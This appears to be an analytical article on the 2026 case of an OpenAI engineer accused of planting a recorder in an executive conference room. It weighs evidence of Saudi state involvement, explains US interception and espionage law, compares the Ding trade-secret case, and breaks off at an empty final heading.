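# Was Saudi Arabia behind the recorder at OpenAI? The state-espionage question in the Alfozan case

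## What Alfozan is accused of and why a state was suspected

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on suspicion of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), a U.S. Department of Justice press release, made the arrest public four days later, on the day a federal court unsealed the complaint, the sworn FBI statement on which the charge rests. Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, and he has pleaded not guilty. They have not charged him with spying for anyone, but he held a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia when the FBI arrested him, and senior US officials treated the arrest as a counterintelligence matter from the first day. Whether the Saudi state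 had any part in the recording remains an open question.

### The company and the engineer

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is one of the few companies that build the most capable AI models. A rival could use its executives' private conversations to decide where to invest, and a foreign government could learn from them how far the technology has come and what Washington has been told about it. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the complaint, meetings in the room often dealt with proprietary research, product plans and business development, along with nonpublic information about OpenAI's technical progress and its "government engagements". Prosecutors wrote in a later filing, reported in ABC News's *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), that executives also used the room to brief government officials and business counterparts.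 A working recorder there might therefore have picked up outsiders too.

People who worry about AI theft usually think of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up a finished model. Weights and source code are stored on servers, and ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed either of them, or any customer data. Speech goes out of date faster than weights do, and its value depends a good deal on who is listening. Early word on OpenAI's commercial partners, for example, might be as valuable to an investor or a competitor as to a ministry, so the choice of target doesn't identify a customer.

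Alfozan is 35, a Saudi citizen and a permanent resident of the United States. According to public profiles cited in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026), he earned a degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2016 and another from Berkeley in 2025, and worked at Meta for five years. He joined OpenAI in July 2025. His LinkedIn page listed his job as engineering lead, and his X profile placed him on the "Agents Platform" (agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). He was a well-placed engineer but not an executive. According to the complaint, he had no authority to enter the conference room or sit in on meetings there.

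### Chronology

Nearly every argument about Saudi involvement depends on dates, because a contact or payment before the recorder was placed has different implications from one after the arrest.

- 28 September 2026: Someone installed the recorder on or about this day, OpenAI concluded afterwards.
- 30 September: An OpenAI team that sweeps the offices for listening devices found it in a USB port on the back of the room's television. The company called in the FBI.
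- 5 October: Alfozan went into the room and looked behind the television, from which the recorder had by then gone. On or about the same day he left a bag in a different room, and OpenAI's security staff found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder inside it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the prosecutors' announcement.
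- 9 October: The FBI arrested him and OpenAI fired him.
- 12 October: He had planned to fly this day from San Francisco to Riyadh, by way of Istanbul, with his wife and infant son. Prosecutors describe the trip as one-way in a filing that The Jerusalem Post quotes in *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.
- 13 October: The court unsealed the complaint and Alfozan made his first appearance.
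- 18 October: Prosecutors filed the detention memo, their argument for holding him until trial, which set out his contacts with Saudis.
- 19 October: Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail. He saw a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not come back to court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).
- 6 November: Alfozan pleaded not guilty.
- Mid-November: A judge set the trial for 20 January 2027, as Constantin reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).
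- 24 November: Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to put up half, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).
- 25 November: Prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, and a hearing on that request was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

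OpenAI told Forlini that in the nine days between the discovery and the arrest it had cut off Alfozan's network access, put him on leave, taken back his equipment and barred him from parts of the office. It said it had also agreed the timing of his dismissal with the FBI so as not to disturb the investigation. Alfozan still walked into the executive room on 5 October, which Forlini calls a continued breakdown in security. ABC News reported that the room had no camera when the recorder was placed there and that OpenAI added one only after finding it, so the company may instead have wanted to see who came back.

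### The charge, and what it leaves out

The filings charge Alfozan with one count of using "or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications. The word "endeavoring" covers attempts, so prosecutors need not prove that he ever listened to a recording. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of the Wall Street Journal's report on his plea. A court could add three years of supervised release. He is presumed innocent, and no jury has yet weighed the allegation in the complaint.

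The interception charge does not depend on whom the recording was for, so a nosy employee and a foreign agent would face the same count. A guilty verdict in January would therefore not by itself show whether Saudi Arabia was involved. An acquittal would not completely rule out Saudi involvement, but it would remove the recording as the basis for the whole suspicion.

The complaint does not detail what Alfozan might have wanted to do with anything he captured, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. It names no recipient and does not allege that Saudi officials asked for the recording, paid for it or received it. Neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak when the case became public, according to Forlini.

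Prosecutors warned in the detention memo that Alfozan could face "additional serious charges", ABC News reported. In November, when his lawyer David Rizk pressed for his release, they objected that Rizk "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete", according to CNBC and Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The objection is fair, because investigators often begin with the charge they can prove soonest, and an encrypted recorder takes time to examine. But more than six weeks after the arrest, he still faced only the interception charge.

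### Why suspicion fell on Saudi Arabia at once

The Justice Department put Alfozan's nationality in the headline of its announcement and used the language of national security in the text. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, promised to protect American intellectual property "from foreign threats", and the FBI's director, Kash Patel, said protecting such technology was among the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities". By the next day, Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026) had reported the one-way tickets. There was also a precedent. In 2019 US prosecutors charged Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, with acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, as Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023) recounts. The kingdom also had an obvious interest in AI, since it owns an AI company,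 Humain. Sherwood News's *OpenAI's plan for "democratic AI"* describes Humain's plans for a very large data centre. Within a week of the announcement, the detention memo disclosed messages from a member of the Saudi royal family.

Most of what people knew in the first few days was background. A Saudi father going home on parental leave would buy tickets to Saudi Arabia whether or not he had bugged a conference room, though the missing return date needs some explanation. The Twitter case is evidence of what Saudi officials have been willing to do, so it is a reason to investigate state involvement, but a weaker reason to believe that Alfozan was working for the state.

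In their statements, Clayton and Patel spoke of threats and priorities, but neither said that Saudi Arabia was behind the recorder. Craig Missakian, the US Attorney whose office brought the case, went further, referring to people "who seek to steal our technology, as alleged in the complaint", although his office had charged Alfozan with interception, not theft.

### Four accounts of the recording

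The evidence on whether Saudi Arabia was behind the recorder is easier to weigh against four separate accounts. The Saudi government could have ordered the recording, let Alfozan understand that it would welcome one, received one it didn't expect, or known nothing about it. All four accounts assume, for the sake of argument, that Alfozan planted the recorder.

On the private-motive account, the recording had nothing to do with any state. Alfozan might have been curious about his prospects at the company, had a grievance, or wanted something he could use in business or sell to a competitor. If this is right, the traces he left should lead to his own affairs or to a private buyer, and his dealings with Saudis should have ordinary explanations in family, friendship and work.

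In the self-started account, Alfozan gathered information to offer to Saudi Arabia without being asked. An engineer thinking of moving to Riyadh might have wanted to arrive with something to offer. If this account is true, we should expect signs that he meant to hand material over, such as notes, drafts or an offer, but no sign that anyone on the Saudi side knew beforehand.

On the encouraged account, people close to the Saudi state recruited him or welcomed his help but did not order the recording. A job offer alone would not establish this, because many employers would like to hire an OpenAI engineer, and a man with an offer from Riyadh could still bug a room for his own reasons. The encouragement has to be part of why he did it. If this account is true, we should expect messages from before 28 September showing that these people were interested in what he knew, or promised him something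 for it, without mentioning a recorder or a room.

In the directed account, which is what most people mean by "spy", Saudi officials asked Alfozan to make the recording or paid him for it. If so, we would expect to find instructions, money, equipment or an agreed way of passing on the results, at least some of it dating from before the recorder was placed.

The difference between the self-started and encouraged accounts may be a single hint in a conversation. A case can also change from one to another, as when a recruiter's flattery gives a man an idea that the recruiter later learns of and likes. The directed account is more clearly distinct, because a request or a payment is a definite event.

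Evidence that somebody on the Saudi side knew about the recording, and from when, would distinguish the four possibilities. Ties to Saudi Arabia would not, because a Saudi engineer with relatives and job prospects in the kingdom would have them under all four, including the first. A message in August asking what OpenAI's executives were discussing would be much stronger evidence than a year of friendly talk about careers. Help that arrived only after the arrest would be weaker evidence than either, since governments do help citizens in trouble abroad.

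Missing evidence is harder to weigh. If Alfozan acted for private motives, a search for Saudi instructions should find nothing. In practice, the same is true if careful people directed him, so the theory that he was directed is difficult to refute outright. But investigators were quoting his WhatsApp messages and private notes in court by 18 October, so they have had a good look at places where a careless man would leave traces. Alfozan was careless if he left his wallet in the same bag as a second recorder.

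## What US law would require for the case to count as state espionage

US prosecutors who think an employee has spied on a company can choose among several federal crimes in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which differ in what must be proved about a foreign state. Prosecutors don't have to prove anything about a foreign state for interception, the crime Alfozan is currently charged with. For economic espionage, they must prove that the defendant intended a foreign state to benefit, or knew that it would, but not that the state asked him to act. A court could therefore convict someone of economic espionage for Saudi Arabia even if the Saudi government had never heard of him.

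| Offence (section of Title 18) | Longest prison term per count | Link to a foreign state |
|---|---|---|
| Interception (2511) | 5 years | None |
| Theft of trade secrets (1832) | 10 years | None |
| Economic espionage (1831) | 15 years | Intent or knowledge that a foreign government, instrumentality or agent will benefit |
| Acting as an unregistered foreign agent (951) | 10 years | Agreement to act under a foreign government's or official's direction or control |
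| Gathering or passing on defence information (793) | 10 years | Usually, reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
| Delivering defence information to a foreign government (794) | Life, or death in limited cases | Delivery or attempted delivery, with intent or reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation |

### Interception

Alfozan is charged under the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023). Prosecutors must prove that he intentionally used a device, or tried to, and that there was a tie to interstate commerce. Using the device on the premises of a business like OpenAI is enough to establish that tie. The definition of "oral communication" elsewhere in the U.S. Code also requires that the speakers had good reason to expect that nobody was intercepting them,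 which executives in a closed conference room could easily show.

Under this federal law, a participant in a conversation may generally record it unless he does so to commit a crime or a civil wrong. An engineer invited to the meeting might have recorded it on his phone without breaking this law, but Alfozan allegedly was not invited.

Disclosing the contents of an illegal recording and using them are separate offences, each carrying up to five years in prison. If investigators found that someone had received a recording, prosecutors could add those counts without establishing whom the recipient worked for. The law also covers anyone who "procures" another person to intercept, so an official who persuaded an employee to plant a recorder could face the same charge as the employee, if the United States could take him into custody.

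### Whether talk can be a trade secret

Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage both require a trade secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), a trade secret can be any kind of business, financial, scientific or technical information, "whether tangible or intangible", however it is stored. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it.

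That definition does not exclude speech. If executives discussed the design of an unreleased model, or when it would go on sale, what they said could qualify even if nobody had written it down. *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, reports that the Justice Department has argued that an employee can steal a secret simply by memorising it. It is much easier to prove that someone recorded a secret than that they memorised it.

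Much of what executives say would not meet the definition, though. A complaint about a colleague, for example, has no economic value to a competitor. Prosecutors say the subjects discussed in the room included product plans and technical progress, which easily fit the definition, and OpenAI's dealings with the government, which may or may not.

Courts have accepted locked rooms, guards, confidentiality agreements and limiting access to people who need to know as reasonable measures to protect a trade secret, according to the Congressional Research Service. OpenAI restricted the room and had a team sweeping the offices for bugs. A defence lawyer would presumably bring up the missing camera, but the law requires only reasonable security.

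The recorder was in place for only about two days, so it may have caught little of value. A defendant could still be convicted of attempting either trade-secret crime, which carries the same maximum sentence as completing it. An attempt requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. Two federal appeals courts, in the Hsu case of 1998 and the Yang case of 2002, held that the information need not be a trade secret as long as the defendant believed it was. A third, in the Lange case of 2002, doubted that selling public information in the mistaken belief that it was secret would always count as an attempt.

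Hiding a recorder in a boardroom looks like a substantial step, but it is harder to prove what the person hoped to hear. Someone who wanted to find out whether their own team would lose its budget, for example, probably did not attempt to steal a trade secret.

### Theft for anybody, and theft for a foreign state

For ordinary trade-secret theft, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received the secret and meant to use it for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, including himself. They must also prove that he intended or knew that this would harm the owner, and that the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce.

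Economic espionage involves the same kinds of taking for a different purpose. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* requires that the defendant intend or know that the offence "will benefit any foreign government, foreign instrumentality, or foreign agent". Prosecutors needn't show that he expected to harm the owner. The benefit need not be money. A 1996 congressional report, which courts use to interpret the law, included "reputational, strategic, or tactical benefit". A ministry would benefit in that sense if it learned how far ahead OpenAI was.

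The beneficiary must be a foreign government, or an instrumentality or agent of one. A foreign instrumentality is any body, including a company, that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A foreign agent, for this purpose, is an officer, employee, proxy, servant, delegate or representative of a foreign government. A private Saudi investor, however rich or well connected, is neither unless he is acting for the government.

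Judge Vince Chhabria has ruled that an economic-espionage charge does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, had asked a court to dismiss his charges because no government had done so. Chhabria refused, writing that the text of the law "requires no such government interaction", as Courthouse News Service's *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reported. He also rejected the argument that Ding must have handed the secrets over, because stealing them with the necessary intent or knowledge was enough.

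Prosecutors can prove economic espionage without finding a handler, but they then usually have to infer the defendant's purpose from what he said and did. They also have to show that he knew what kind of information he was taking, and courts disagree on how specific that knowledge must be. Some require only that he knew the information was proprietary, while a federal trial court in California, in the 2009 Chung case, required knowledge that it was a trade secret.

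Prosecutors also need approval from senior Justice Department officials to charge economic espionage, but not to charge ordinary trade-secret theft. This is another reason why the lack of an economic espionage charge so far is only weak evidence against state involvement.

### Foreign agents and defence secrets

Section 951 comes closer to what most people mean by a spy for Saudi Arabia. It applies to a person who acts in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General, and it defines an agent as someone who agrees to operate under the direction or control of a foreign government or official. The crime doesn't require passing on secrets or being paid, though payment is good evidence of an agreement. Sympathizing with a government or hoping to please it is not enough to make someone its agent.

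Instructions and cash are much better evidence of control than friendly messages, and US prosecutors described both in a recent Chinese case. They charged Liren Lai and Yuance Chen as unregistered agents in 2025, and a US court sentenced each man to 30 months in October 2026. The case involved attempts to recruit American military personnel, according to EconoTimes' *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in U.S. China Intelligence Case* (2026). The Justice Department described a $10,000 cash drop in 2022 and said that Lai later received directions to help with another payment of about $20,000.

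Sections 793 and 794, the classical espionage laws, protect information about national defence. Section 793 covers, among other things, gathering such information with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Section 794 covers delivering it to a foreign government. The Congressional Research Service thinks these laws are likely to matter in a trade-secret case only if the secret is also classified or defence information.

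Most of OpenAI's confidential information is commercial. Executives reportedly briefed government officials in the bugged room, so a recorder there could conceivably have picked up something about defence, but the charge against Alfozan contains no allegation that it did.

### One recording, five versions of the facts

If an engineer hides a recorder in a room like OpenAI's and captures talk about an unreleased model, he has committed interception whatever his purpose. The other charges depend on what he planned to do with the recording and who else was involved.

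If he keeps the recording for himself, interception may be his only crime. If he is merely curious, he does not intend an economic benefit to anyone, so he has not committed trade-secret theft. If he listens to decide when to sell his shares in the company, prosecutors could add a count for using the contents. They could also try to argue theft, since the economic benefit can go to the thief himself. They would still have to prove that he expected the company to be harmed, which is doubtful if he only wanted to time a sale.

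A sale to an American rival would be a much simpler case. Prosecutors could charge him with interception, disclosure and trade-secret theft. If the rival knew what it was buying, it would also be guilty of theft, and a court could fine it up to $5 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is greater. Economic espionage would not apply because no foreign state would be involved, even though the damage to the company might be just as bad.

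Suppose he plans to take the recording to his next employer, a Saudi state-owned AI company such as Humain, where nobody has asked for it or knows it exists. This self-started account can be economic espionage, because a state-owned company is a foreign instrumentality and he expects it to benefit. He is not an unregistered agent, because he has not agreed to act for the Saudi government. He could also face the theft charge.

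In this third version, the plan would be hard to prove. An engineer may change jobs and take his skills with him, and a job application to a state-owned company is weak evidence of a plan involving the recording. He must also have the plan when he commits the crime. If he thought of the new employer only after making the recording, prosecutors would have to rely on a later act, such as copying the file or perhaps just keeping it, since possessing a stolen secret can also be economic espionage.

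State ownership of a company doesn't guarantee its conviction for economic espionage. Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted the state-owned Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua of that charge after a trial without a jury, the Daily Journal reported. The case was heard in the same federal court district where Alfozan faces trial.

A request from a Saudi royal is hard to classify because the royal family has thousands of members, many of whom have no government post. If the royal is a minister, or is passing on a minister's request, he is a foreign agent, and the engineer who knowingly helps him commits economic espionage. The engineer may well be an unregistered agent too, having agreed to act on an official's instructions. If the royal is an investor who wants an advantage for his own fund, the case is legally much like the sale to an American rival, except that the buyer is foreign. It can be hard to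 tell family business from state business in an absolute monarchy, and prosecutors would have to persuade a jury that the request was state business.

If a ministry paid for the recording, prosecutors could bring every charge except the defence ones on the facts as given, and they could bring those too if the executives had been discussing defence secrets. One count each of interception, theft, economic espionage and acting as an unregistered agent carries a combined maximum of 40 years in prison. A conviction under section 951 would amount to a finding that the Saudi state was behind the recording only in this version and in the one where the royal's request was official.

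### How the economic-espionage charges against Ding failed

The Ding prosecution is the leading test of how these laws apply to AI secrets, and it shows how much proof of a state link a court may demand. Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. From spring 2022 he copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

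The trade secrets among them concerned Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. While taking them, Ding was building a career in China. By June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer at a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

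His links to the Chinese state came later and were weaker. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, and wrote that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled entities with a supercomputer and custom chips. In his closing argument, defence lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury that "for months and months and months he apparently intended to do stuff" but never did it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

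On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. It had deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

Chhabria doubted the espionage counts. At a hearing in June, he pointed out that Ding had finished uploading the files by April 2023, while the evidence of his plans with state entities came from September and October. He said it was a "real stretch" to infer from that later evidence what Ding had intended when he uploaded the files. Prosecutors replied that Ding had conceived the plan as early as May 2022, and that downloading the same files to his own laptop in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria responded that they had not presented the December download to the jury as a theft.

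On 20 August the judge threw out all seven economic-espionage convictions but left the seven for theft in place, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He had seen no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets. He wrote that by late 2023 the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

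That last distinction is a fine one, because someone who plans to sell a government a supercomputer presumably knows that the government will benefit from it, and such knowledge is enough under the statute. The timing problem seems the stronger ground for the ruling. It would also matter more for Alfozan. If he formed a plan to work for a Saudi state company only in October, that plan would not show why anyone placed a recorder on or about 28 September.

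Chhabria's ruling doesn't bind the judge in Alfozan's case, but any prosecutor considering an economic espionage charge there will have read it. Prosecutors usually prove intent to benefit a foreign government through communications, payments or a documented relationship, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. A defendant's ineptitude is one of the things that can undermine proof of a foreign purpose, according to Adams and Brown (2026), *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*. Chhabria wrote that the evidence showed Ding's theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The wallet in the bag might help Alfozan's defence as a sign of similar ineptitude.

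On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Chhabria also imposed a fine, which Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives as $2,500 and Business Today (2026) as $25,000. The sentence was light for seven counts that each carried up to ten years.

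Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October, the US government imposed sanctions on his company, Zhisuan, and on four entities connected with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions law applies to foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, so the State Department could use it without proving that Ding had worked for China.

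## Evidence from the office: the recorders, the camera footage and the chatbot prompts

US prosecutors could show that Ding had copied some 14,000 pages from Google. Against Alfozan, they have a memory card from OpenAI's conference room that nobody had managed to read when they charged him, a second recorder, camera footage and two sets of questions that someone typed into AI systems. Together these are fairly strong evidence that Alfozan planted the recorder, but much weaker evidence of whom he planted it for.

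### The recorder behind the television

The first recorder was about the size of a thumb and was hidden in toilet paper. It had a microphone and could connect to a camera, according to *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested after hiding recording device in conference room*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Its builder started with a commercial circuit board made by a Chinese company, Gioino reported. Many electronics come from China, so the board doesn't point to a customer there or anywhere else.

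Someone compiled the recorder's firmware, its built-in software, on 28 September, the day OpenAI thinks the device went into the room, so the final version probably wasn't running before then. OpenAI held its developer conference in San Francisco the next day. The executives may have been at the conference and left the room empty, or used the room to meet partners who were in town. Which they did could greatly affect what the recorder caught.

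OpenAI said that it had used its own AI models to work out where the device came from and which employee had planted it, but did not explain how. The clearest link made public is the device's MAC address, a number meant to be unique to one piece of network hardware. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that someone using a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife mentioned this address when asking about the device on 27 and 28 September. A matching address ties the recorder to the account far more firmly than a similar make or design would, though it doesn't show who was using the account.

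### The account in his wife's name

Between 24 and 30 September, someone used the same account to get help building a recorder that would run continuously and encrypting what it stored. Other requests were about listening live, and then about a second and third unit. According to Gioino, investigators attribute the requests to Alfozan because the account contained references to his own chatbot account and the two accounts shared unique identifiers and internet addresses.

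The internet addresses prove little, since a married couple at home normally share a connection. The identifiers are better evidence if they show that somebody logged in to both accounts from one laptop or phone, but couples also borrow each other's devices. The inference that Alfozan typed the prompts therefore rests largely on evidence from outside the account. He was the one who worked at OpenAI, and prosecutors allege that he carried a similar recorder in his bag and looked behind the television.

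Prosecutors have not charged his wife in the complaint. She would be an obvious witness on who used her account, but she left the United States with their son immediately after the arrest, according to a prosecution filing quoted in The Jerusalem Post.

If Alfozan used her account to cover his tracks, he presumably knew he was doing something he shouldn't, but he would have had reason to hide it from his employer with or without a Saudi handler. He might also just have used whichever account was already open. When Gioino wrote, nobody had said publicly whether the chatbot was ChatGPT. If it was, the builder discussed the recorder with a product of the company he was about to bug, and OpenAI may have had the records all along.

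### Searches for rooms and executives

Alfozan put the other set of questions to a productivity agent, an AI system that OpenAI's staff use internally. According to the complaint, he asked it about building addresses, meeting rooms, their calendars and their capacity over about a month, ending on 16 September. He asked which rooms could hold six or more people. Kanchwala reported that he also asked about "leadership and exec" locations and where external partners usually met.

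The chatbot prompts are linked to Alfozan more directly, because employees presumably use a company tool under their own names. His purpose in asking the questions has to be inferred. Engineers look for meeting rooms all the time, so a question about capacity would mean nothing on its own. It is harder to think of an ordinary reason for an engineer to ask where the leadership sits and where outside partners meet, though he could have been hoping to pitch an idea to someone. According to Gioino's account of the complaint, he picked the room after these searches because confidential discussions took place there. The sequence of events reasonably supports that motive but doesn't prove it.

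If the searches were scouting, the plan was under way by about mid-August, some six weeks before anyone installed the recorder. A request from a Saudi official that prompted the plan should therefore have reached Alfozan by then. A message from late September could have changed the plan or encouraged him to finish, but it would have come too late to start it. The defence could reply that the August searches were innocent, in which case the plan may have been only days old when he started building.

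### The footage and the bag

The room had no camera when the device was planted, so no footage shows anyone planting it. KQED captioned a still from 5 October as Alfozan planting a recorder, but the recorder behind the television was gone by then. Other reports of the complaint describe him only as checking behind the television.

Cameras elsewhere in the offices had filmed him near the room during September. Gioino counts ten days, while the Associated Press story on ABC News says "a half-dozen occasions", and both rely on the complaint. On 28 September he was near the room from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. That seems a long time to spend near a room he had no authority to enter, but its significance depends on whether his desk was nearby and how many other employees passed the room that afternoon.

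The footage from 5 October is better evidence. It shows Alfozan inside the room at about 1:20 p.m., looking at the exact spot where the recorder had been. He also had a recorder in his bag, which makes the innocent explanations a defence lawyer might offer hard to believe, such as that he was looking for a cable or had heard colleagues talking about a bug and was curious.

Alfozan had left the bag in a printer room. Security staff took out the recorder, which Reuters described as customised like the first. Alfozan told the company that he had lost the bag and collected it from lost property around noon on 6 October. He then wrote to say that a credit card, about $500 in cash, headphones, sunglasses and a power bank had been "stolen". The list Gioino quotes does not include the recorder.

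Somebody with an innocent reason to carry a home-made electronic device would probably have put it on that list with the sunglasses. Leaving it off suggests that he knew what it was and didn't want to discuss it. He must also have realised by then that whoever went through the bag might have the recorder. Fear of arrest could therefore explain anything he did from 6 October onwards to get help or leave the country, and a man who feared arrest might turn to his own government whether or not it had known about the recording.

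OpenAI, the alleged victim, supplied much of this evidence. Its staff found and dated the first recorder, copied the card and searched the bag, and its systems presumably held the record of the room searches. That doesn't make the evidence wrong, and an FBI agent swore to the complaint, but Alfozan's lawyers have yet to test the company's methods in front of a jury.

### What the recorder may have captured

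Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, so the recorder was well placed to catch something valuable, but it is unknown whether it did. OpenAI made a forensic copy of the memory card, but according to the FBI agent "none of the files on it could be recovered or decrypted". An AFP report in Al-Monitor, *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026), also said it was unclear what information, if any, the device had collected.

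The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement said that OpenAI had found the contents encrypted. Gioino noticed that the FBI agent was more careful, writing that they "may have been" encrypted. The difference could matter at a trial. Investigators might open an encrypted recording and learn what Alfozan heard, if they find the key or he gives it to them. If the files are damaged or never held any speech, nobody will recover anything from them.

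Some of the audio may also have left the building. The card apparently did not, since OpenAI had found the recorder before Alfozan came back to look behind the television. The chatbot requests covered recovering recordings from the card after removing it, so he may have planned to collect at least some of them by hand. But the requests also covered live listening. If that feature worked, someone could have heard the meetings, and perhaps recorded them elsewhere, without the card.

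OpenAI said it had seen no sign of Alfozan taking model weights, source code or customer data. This is reassuring about the company's most valuable files, and it counts against the idea that he was stealing whatever he could reach. But the statement doesn't cover conversations, and the recorders could have captured two days of executive meetings even if he took no files.

In November, Alfozan's lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny. If so, investigators had probably recovered nothing useful from the card six weeks after his arrest, though they were still working on the case.

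### Would a state do it this way?

OpenAI called the recorder "sophisticated", which describes the electronics better than the concealment. The builder apparently wanted encryption and live listening and adapted the software to provide them. But he hid the device by wrapping it in toilet paper, and a team whose job was to look for bugs found it after about two days. OpenAI also had a reason to call the device sophisticated, since a company looks less careless if an advanced device got past its security.

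An engineer with a chatbot could plausibly have made such a recorder in his spare time, and the prompts suggest that somebody did, so even the electronics don't point to a government laboratory. Asking a chatbot for technical help isn't a sign of incompetence, especially in an engineer at OpenAI, but it was amateurish to leave a written record of the project in an account that investigators could trace to his household. He also scouted using his employer's own software and left the spare recorder in a bag with his identification.

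All this is evidence against the directed account, at least if a professional intelligence service ran the operation. Such a service could have supplied a finished recorder and told him not to type his plans into anything. If the scouting began in August, it would have had time to do so. The first known requests for help with the recorder date from 24 September, four days before it went into the room. That timing seems to fit a man working to his own schedule better than one waiting for someone else to supply the device.

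The usual reply is that states often use untrained insiders. A government recruits an employee because he already has a badge and his colleagues' trust, and it may prefer that he buy his own equipment so that nobody can trace it to an embassy. The former Twitter manager whom US prosecutors charged with acting as a Saudi agent was an office worker too. An official or royal who asked an engineer for news from inside OpenAI might also be an amateur who knew no more than the engineer about hiding a microphone.

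This reply is correct, but it applies best to insiders who only have to copy what they can already see. Alfozan had no right to be in the executive conference room. A handler who wanted that room bugged would in effect have been asking him to break in, and would have had more reason than usual to give him proper equipment and advice. The argument about untraceable equipment is also risky, because if professional tools would suggest a state and amateur tools would suggest a careful state, the tools can't be evidence for or against state involvement.

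The amateur methods are some evidence against Saudi direction. Suppose, for illustration, that Saudi officials directing an insider would leave him to build his own recorder one time in three, while an engineer acting without them would nearly always have to build his own. Finding a home-made recorder would then cut the odds that they directed him to about a third of what they were before. A single message from them containing instructions would easily outweigh that evidence.

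The methods don't help much in choosing among the other three accounts, because he would have had to build the device himself whether he was curious, ambitious or flattered by a recruiter. The scale of the plan is a bit more informative. OpenAI said it had evidence that he meant to put more recorders in sensitive areas of its offices, and the chatbot requests mentioned a third unit, although the published reports describe only two. A merely curious employee wouldn't need three recorders. Several devices suggest that he wanted a steady supply of information, which could be useful to an investor or a rival company as well as to a government.

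His question about external partners fits a commercial motive rather well. According to Al-Monitor, a LinkedIn profile matching his name listed a venture-capital firm among his former employers, and early news of OpenAI's deals is worth money to people in that business. It would also be valuable to a Saudi state company that wanted to become a partner. But none of the reported searches concerned government visitors, although executives briefed officials in the room. If a ministry had sent him to find out what Washington knew, one would expect him to look up those visitors first.

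## Evidence from messages, travel and money: Alfozan's Saudi contacts

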